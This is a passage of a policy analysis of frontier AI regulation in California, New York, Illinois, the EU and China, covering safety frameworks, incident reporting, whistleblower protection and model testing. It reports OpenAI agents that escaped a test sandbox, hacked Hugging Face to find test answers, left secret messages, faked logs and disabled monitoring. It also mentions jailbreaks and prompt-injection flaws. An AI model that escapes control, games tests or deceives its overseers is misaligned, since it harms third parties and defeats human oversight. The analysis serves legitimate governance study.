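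Another problem with using the study to judge SB 53 is that the two highest scores, for Anthropic and OpenAI, went to documents the companies did not write for the new law. The researchers scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document, because they considered it more comprehensive than the framework Anthropic had written for California. They scored OpenAI before it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

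### What changed after the law

Most of the practices SB 53 requires existed before the law. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and all twelve companies in the SaferAI study had one before the law took effect. The drop in transparency scores also happened before it took effect, so the drop is evidence about voluntary disclosure rather than SB 53.

New compliance documents are the clearest change. Anthropic published one in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, said developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks and praised the law for leaving them flexibility. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. It said the document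 explained how its practices fit the law's requirements, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

OpenAI did disclose some new information. It now describes three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It also admits that its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory, and sets no tiers for it. It is hard to say how much of this disclosure is due to California's law, because the same document serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU, and its four risk categories match those in the EU Code.

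Other changes came after the law but were not clearly caused by it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the company's chief scientist explained the change by pointing to competitors who were "blazing ahead".

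### When companies write their own rules

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but sets almost no minimum for what the company must promise in it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise as little as possible. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did roughly this, making detailed commitments in its voluntary policy but writing a framework for California that defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

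OpenAI's framework is similarly loose. It rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, but it does not define acceptable in numbers or list the safeguards that each tier requires. The company "may" seek outside experts and applies safeguards "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues had found similar wording in the older frameworks, so the law did not create the habit, but it did give developers more reason to avoid being precise.

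Three disputes from 2026 show how this works in practice. The first involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, at this rating, the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that SB 53 made this promise binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model could not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to test this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

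OpenAI's newer framework soon caused a similar argument. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after the framework. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and said it was confident that it complied with the law. The Midas Project objects that this assessment leaves out loss of control. Stelling and colleagues did find related risks in the Preparedness Framework, such as a model copying itself without permission, but including those risks in a framework is not the same as reporting a model's risk tier.

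The text partly supports both sides. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which seems to let it skip these estimates. But it also writes that models go through evaluations before release to see whether they may have reached a new tier, and that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss-of-control harm. SB 53 requires a summary of the results of any assessment under the framework. If OpenAI did the loss-of-control assessment, it should have summarised the result. If it didn't, it has to explain why its description of its practice was wrong. The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument, though a court might read the qualifying phrase differently.

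Google's case concerned what counts as a new model. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. Under SB 53, a company's own framework describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified", so the company has a large say in when it must publish a report.

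Precise promises are much easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI committed not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, so anyone could see that the model exceeded the limit. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

But more precise wording may simply move the problem from the developer's promise to its tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it. If crossing a threshold means stopping work while competitors carry on, the people who measure the model have a reason to find that it falls just short.

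Gallagher would have someone else write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board with technical expertise sets the rules that companies must follow, under a federal regulator's supervision. The objection to doing this for AI is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues include how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

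The state could take a smaller step without knowing the right threshold. It could let each company choose its own, but require it to specify the test, the result that would cross the threshold, and what the company would then do. Companies could still set the threshold too high, but a reader could at least tell when they had crossed it.

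## Reporting incidents to governments

Developers describe their plans in safety frameworks and use incident reports to tell a government that something has already gone wrong, sometimes while there is still time to act. Whether a developer has to file a report depends mostly on how the law defines an incident. California concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

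### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

1. Weights: someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
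3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the way it does so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only type of incident that must be reported even if nobody is harmed. The catastrophe category uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

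The report can be short. The state must ask for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary every year.

| Law | What to report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police |
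| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nearly the same | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
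| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases |
| China's Interim Measures | Illegal content, and users breaking the law with the service | The relevant authorities | No fixed number of days |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No duty to report each incident; developers of the largest models must monitor and respond to incidents | Science ministry, which receives the results of their safety measures | None for single incidents |

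The law firm Freshfields points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. The EU definition covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a medical chatbot's advice killed one patient, the EU definition would cover the death, but California's probably would not, because nobody would have lost control of the model and one death is not a catastrophe under SB 53.

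The Code of Practice sets deadlines that run from when a developer learns of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer has more time to report a death than a hack, which can spread before the authorities hear about it. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

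### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke into its systems to look for them.

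The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, quotes a press report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face said the attack affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

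The public found out about the intrusion because Hugging Face, the victim, noticed and stopped it, then announced it on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI then connected the attack to its own test and said so on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The agents also got into accounts belonging to users of at least two other services.

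OpenAI published a detailed account in late August and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. It also reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

### Why California said the law did not apply

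At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Neither went through the four categories in the remarks Mission Local quoted, but the published facts can be compared with each.

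| Category | Facts of the incident | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No known access to a frontier model's weights; no known injury | No |
| Catastrophe | An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, but with damage far below the required scale | No, on a natural reading |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control, but no known injury followed | No |
| Deception | Agents hid some of what they were doing from OpenAI during a hacking test | Arguable |

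The argument for the deception category is stronger than the state's answer suggests, because the agents' behavior looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. Mission Local, drawing on the outside researchers' report, says the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the models to escape or falsify logs. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it writes that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test.

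California's stronger argument is that the statute requires the deception to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute does not define "materially", and the state could say that stealing test answers is far less serious than a billion-dollar attack. But models that can escape, attack a company and conceal some of what they did seem to make a much worse attack more likely. Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its detailed account, so the office may have reached its view without much of the evidence on deception.

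The developer first decides whether an event qualifies. If it decides against reporting, the state receives no report from it to review. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the office is required to review only reports from developers.

A later discovery may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, but the state would still need evidence of deception and of the increased risk. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

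### Would another law have caught it?

The New York and Illinois laws, neither of which was in force in July 2026, would probably have given the same result as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two states, which suggests that the whole dispute would again depend on the deception category. New York and Illinois set a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but this matters only if the company has to report the incident.

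The EU rules probably would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The Code of Practice expressly includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and this one seems serious enough to qualify. OpenAI would then have had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved.

This inference is uncertain for two reasons. First, the AI Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI could argue that a break-in that caused none of the listed harms falls outside the legal duty, whatever the voluntary Code says. Second, the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. OpenAI had already released one of the two models, which strengthens the case for reporting, but the duty would be harder to apply to an incident involving only the unreleased model. Reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI made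 one.

China's reporting rule would not have applied to a similar internal test in China, and South Korea's law would not have required a separate report even if it covered the model.

### Proposals to widen the trigger

The legislature had considered a wider definition of an incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to reduce opposition, including limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested groups.

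Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told KQED soon after the incident that he still considered SB 53 strong, but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. An incident could qualify, for example, because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

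On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

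This wording would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means that reporting would not have to wait for an injury. But it covers only danger to third parties. If a model escaped its test environment and disabled the developer's monitoring but never left the company's network, that would not count as a serious incident under the proposal, although it may be the best warning of a later attack. In the state's view, the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53 because of what the models did and the harm that followed. The gap is not really about models in training, because SB 53 already covers unreleased models.

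Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, said the proposed duties could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. Kimura accepts that the protections may be needed anyway. His objection is weaker while the law applies only to training runs above 10^26 operations, since any company that can pay for such a run can probably pay for some monitoring.

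The trigger does not seem to have changed since then. The governor's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on September 30 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In November, Singer and colleagues still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

### Too many reports or too few

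A wide definition of an incident catches more early warnings, but it also brings in reports of events that turn out not to matter. If developers had to report every time a model broke a rule during a test, the government would need a large technical staff to find the few reports that deserved attention. A narrow definition reduces that work but can miss an event that precedes a disaster.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. American aviation combines a narrow reporting requirement with a broad voluntary system. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and a short list of serious incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report almost any safety concern in confidence to NASA's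 Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The NASA system grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. A rule that required reports only of crashes would not have covered the United crew's near miss.

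NASA now receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and employs experienced aviation staff to read them. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person files a report within ten days, which gives people a reason to report. SB 53 offers developers no similar protection, so a company that reports a doubtful case may be giving the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit.

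So far, serious AI incidents seem few enough that a small office could read a report on every one. An Anthropic employee testified that after the Hugging Face attack, the company searched 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had published only 27 of them. The two companies' counts come from their own searches, though, and would probably rise if the law required more thorough ones.

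California could copy the aviation arrangement fairly easily. It could require companies to report quickly whenever a model gets into someone else's systems or disables its developer's monitoring, and let them include smaller failures in the confidential risk summaries that SB 53 already requires them to send. Singer and colleagues consider how to sort incident information one of the main choices the state still has to make.

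### Whistleblowers

Employees can give a government the same information without waiting for their company to decide that an incident qualifies. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

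A developer cannot retaliate against whistleblowers or use a contract to keep them quiet. If an employee proves that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

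This route is wider than the duty to report incidents, because it covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. If an OpenAI safety researcher had seen the June alert and reasonably believed that the agents could cause a catastrophe, SB 53 would have protected a report to the Attorney General, even if the company had no incident it was required to report. A network engineer who saw the same alert might not have been protected, because the job did not include managing those risks. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but mainly when they report a violation of law, so it is less useful when the company has not broken one.

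The late amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from its whistleblower protection, according to the Assembly committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises those amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The criticism seems right about contractors, at least, because developers bring in outsiders to test their models, and some of them will see dangerous behavior before most employees do.

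Illinois's protections take effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, they include an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these as going beyond California's rules. Illinois employees can also use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so workers there have to rely on the state's general labor law. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and, unlike SB 53, covers contractors, but it does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous internal channel.

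## Safety testing before and after release

The attack on Hugging Face began as an OpenAI safety test, and no law specified how the company should run it. A law that requires testing can specify which dangers to test for, how thorough the tests must be, who runs them and what result is good enough. California leaves nearly all of this to the developer. The EU specifies more, and China sets numerical requirements for the question banks, the samples and the pass marks.

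| Regime | What the tests cover | Who tests | Pass mark | What a bad result means for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by methods the developer chooses | Developer | Developer's choice | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Four listed risks, plus others the developer identifies | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer's choice, but measurable | Under the Code of Practice, no release until the risks are acceptable |
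| EU, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, data quality, human oversight and similar requirements | Usually the developer; an outside body in some cases | Thresholds the developer sets in advance | No sale without a completed assessment |
| China, public services able to sway opinion | 31 risks, mostly about content | Developer, then the authorities | 90% safe answers, 95% refusals | No filing, so no lawful launch |

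A large developer in California, New York or Illinois has to run only the tests it commits to in its own safety framework. These could range from a short quiz for the model to a two-week attempt to get it to help with a pathogen.

### The EU's sequence for the most powerful models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. Developers must also assess and mitigate the risks. But the article does not name particular tests, and standard protocols for dangers such as loss of control are still limited.

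Most of the detail on how the EU expects developers to test is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the EU's AI Act, and a developer that does not sign the Code has to satisfy Article 55 of the Act some other way.

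If the developer of the coding model that a criminal used to attack a hospital had signed the Code, its first step before release would be to identify the model's risks. Every signatory must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, all of which OpenAI's framework also covers.

The developer also has to look for other risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. For example, a scenario might describe a criminal with modest skills using the model to shut down a hospital's network.

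Next, the developer tests the model. The tests can include question sets, simulated networks, attempts to break the safeguards, or studies of how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Some tests must be open-ended, to catch abilities nobody predicted. The testers also have to try at least as hard as the attackers in the scenario would. If a criminal gang could connect the model to hacking tools and retrain it to stop refusing, the testers must do the same.

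Under the Code, testers should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal data. They also need enough computing power, and enough engineers to fix broken tests that would understate the model's abilities. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

The developer then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For each of the four listed risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The developer also estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, though the estimate can be a label such as "moderate". It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users find a way around the safeguards.

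If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary. The developer then adds safeguards and repeats the identification, analysis and comparison. Once it decides the risks are acceptable, it sends the AI Office its model report, which must include the test results and at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the office see whether the model really failed a hacking task or stopped for another reason, such as a software bug.

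After release, the developer continues testing with quicker evaluations at points it chose in advance, such as when it gives the model new tools. It also gathers evidence from users, malware collections and incident reports. It must give some independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an existing safe one. The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

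The Code requires high-quality tests but leaves the most important judgement to the developer, which decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its model meets that standard. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, but it has no official figure for acceptable risk to compare it with.

### When the EU requires outside evaluators

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially or managerially and is free to reach its own conclusions.

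One exception covers a model that is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not add to the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a company's most capable model yet almost certainly could not. The exception has a weakness because a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference even if it never went through the full process, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

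The other exception applies when the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so developers may well need this exception. Evaluators who are appointed have often had only limited access to the model, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

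### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The EU regulates high-risk systems more like machinery or medical devices. The developer of a CV-screening tool, for example, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer must also set measures and thresholds that suit the tool's purpose, then test the tool against them.

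For most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The EU has postponed these rules, which now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

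A conformity assessment restricts release more firmly than the Code does, because selling the system without one is illegal. But it covers only the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. An assessment of a CV-screening tool could show that the tool rejects too many older applicants, but would be unlikely to examine whether the underlying language model can write malware.

### How China tests a chatbot

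In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it launches a generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators may take down a publicly available service that has not completed its filing, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes the assessment. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, which explains the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected it to become binding in practice because companies have to submit their test questions, blocked keywords and data-labelling rules with the application. The final version kept most of the draft's core provisions, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, so most of Bit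 Wise's analysis still applies.

The assessment starts with the training data. A company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

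The company then tests the model's answers using three banks of questions.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 questions across all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Does it refuse what it should? | 500 questions on 17 of the risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
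| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and on gender and health | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. Companies must update the question banks at least once a month and reassess the model after an important upgrade. They must also monitor what users type once the service is open.

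Developers can hire an outside firm to run these tests, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost none had. The authorities also test the model before launch, and local regulators often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a 97 percent refusal rate.

The pass marks are a less precise measure of danger than they seem, because the overall score combines very different risks. The score itself is fairly reliable, since sampling error is only about two percentage points either way for a model that scores 90 percent on 1,000 questions. But the standard requires at least 20 questions about endangering someone's physical or mental health, which is 1 percent of the smallest permitted bank. A sample of 1,000 questions from that bank would include about ten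 of them, and a model could fail all ten and still score 99 percent.

The tests also put less pressure on a model than a determined user would. Bit Wise points out that the draft required only questions and answers, without sustained attempts to get the model to answer after it refuses. In practice, Chinese services have other defences, such as filters on users' messages and rules that end a conversation after a refusal.

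### How much of China's test concerns physical danger

The 31 risks fall into five groups: "socialist core values" (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (five), the rights of other people (seven), and the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive services such as medicine (two).

China's testing standard gives political content priority but also covers other risks. Its main question bank must have at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on core values, a group that includes terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. But the standard requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each core-values risk, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and no minimum for other risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the testing rules put the regime's political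 security first.

The test barely covers catastrophic risks. Its list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a bomb might come under terrorism or harm to health, but a company could comply with a question bank that never mentions pathogens or malware. An earlier technical document from February 2024 had told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise found that the drafters of the national standard removed this passage.

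Chinese institutions test for some of these dangers outside the filing system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute, invites companies to submit models for assessment, though they don't need a good rating to launch a service. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 the academy rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", but anonymised most of the detailed results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models the academy later tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

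The Chinese government's priorities may be widening. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. By September, China's AI regulator had also warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*). That month, the minister of state security listed six major AI risks and put threats to political security first, but also described American models' hacking ability as a danger to China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The standard's list of 31 risks has not yet changed in response to these warnings.

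### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test for many of the dangers that China's standard leaves out. Both rely on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

Some developers give the institutes extensive access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the British institute confidential details of its safeguards, a version of a model trained not to refuse requests, and the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for misuse. Unlike ordinary users, testers with this access can assess what the model is able to do separately from how well the safeguards stop people from using that ability. The institutes don't need a developer's permission to test models with downloadable weights.

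Their tests have found problems. In 2025, the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre also tested DeepSeek's models and found them far more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing. That comparison deserves some caution because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. However, outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests.

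The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work across many harmful requests. But they had become harder to find. Finding one for biological misuse took minutes on one model and hours on another released about six months later.

Neither institute can stop a release. A developer can ignore their findings, launch before they have finished or stop giving them access. The British institute has said since its founding that it will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. Because a bad result cannot block a product, companies are probably more willing to cooperate, but testing also has the least influence over the companies that most need it.

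Governments also have other ways to restrict a model. According to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of a *Times of India* report, the Trump administration used emergency export controls in June 2026 to cut off Anthropic's most advanced models for all users outside the United States. If this account is right, the federal government could stop access to a model within days, but it used export powers unrelated to the testing agreements.

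Few other governments are ready to do this kind of testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had made more progress on institutions than on technical evaluation and verification.

### A duty to test and a duty not to release

A law can require a company to test a model without forbidding it to release a dangerous one. In California, a developer could find that its model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, summarise the finding in its transparency report and release the model the same day. This would violate SB 53 only if the developer's own framework had promised otherwise.

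New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through serious criminal conduct by a model acting with little human involvement. The bill would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December under an agreement with legislators that removed the ban on deploying such models.

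The case for the prohibition is that testing does little good if a company can ignore the result. Developers would also have found the prohibition hard to avoid by wording their promises carefully, because it depended on the risk itself. A developer that avoided testing its model would still have broken the law if the release created an unreasonable risk. Courts are familiar with that standard and often apply it by weighing the likelihood and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it.

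Opponents of such a rule can reply that courts usually have much better information than they would have here. Suppose a model might enable a $1 billion cyberattack. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $100,000, and a useful model's benefits would easily outweigh that. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 million, and the developer might have to add expensive safeguards or delay release. Current tests cannot distinguish these two cases, so the developer would have to guess before release, and a court might judge that guess after a disaster, when the risk would look obvious.

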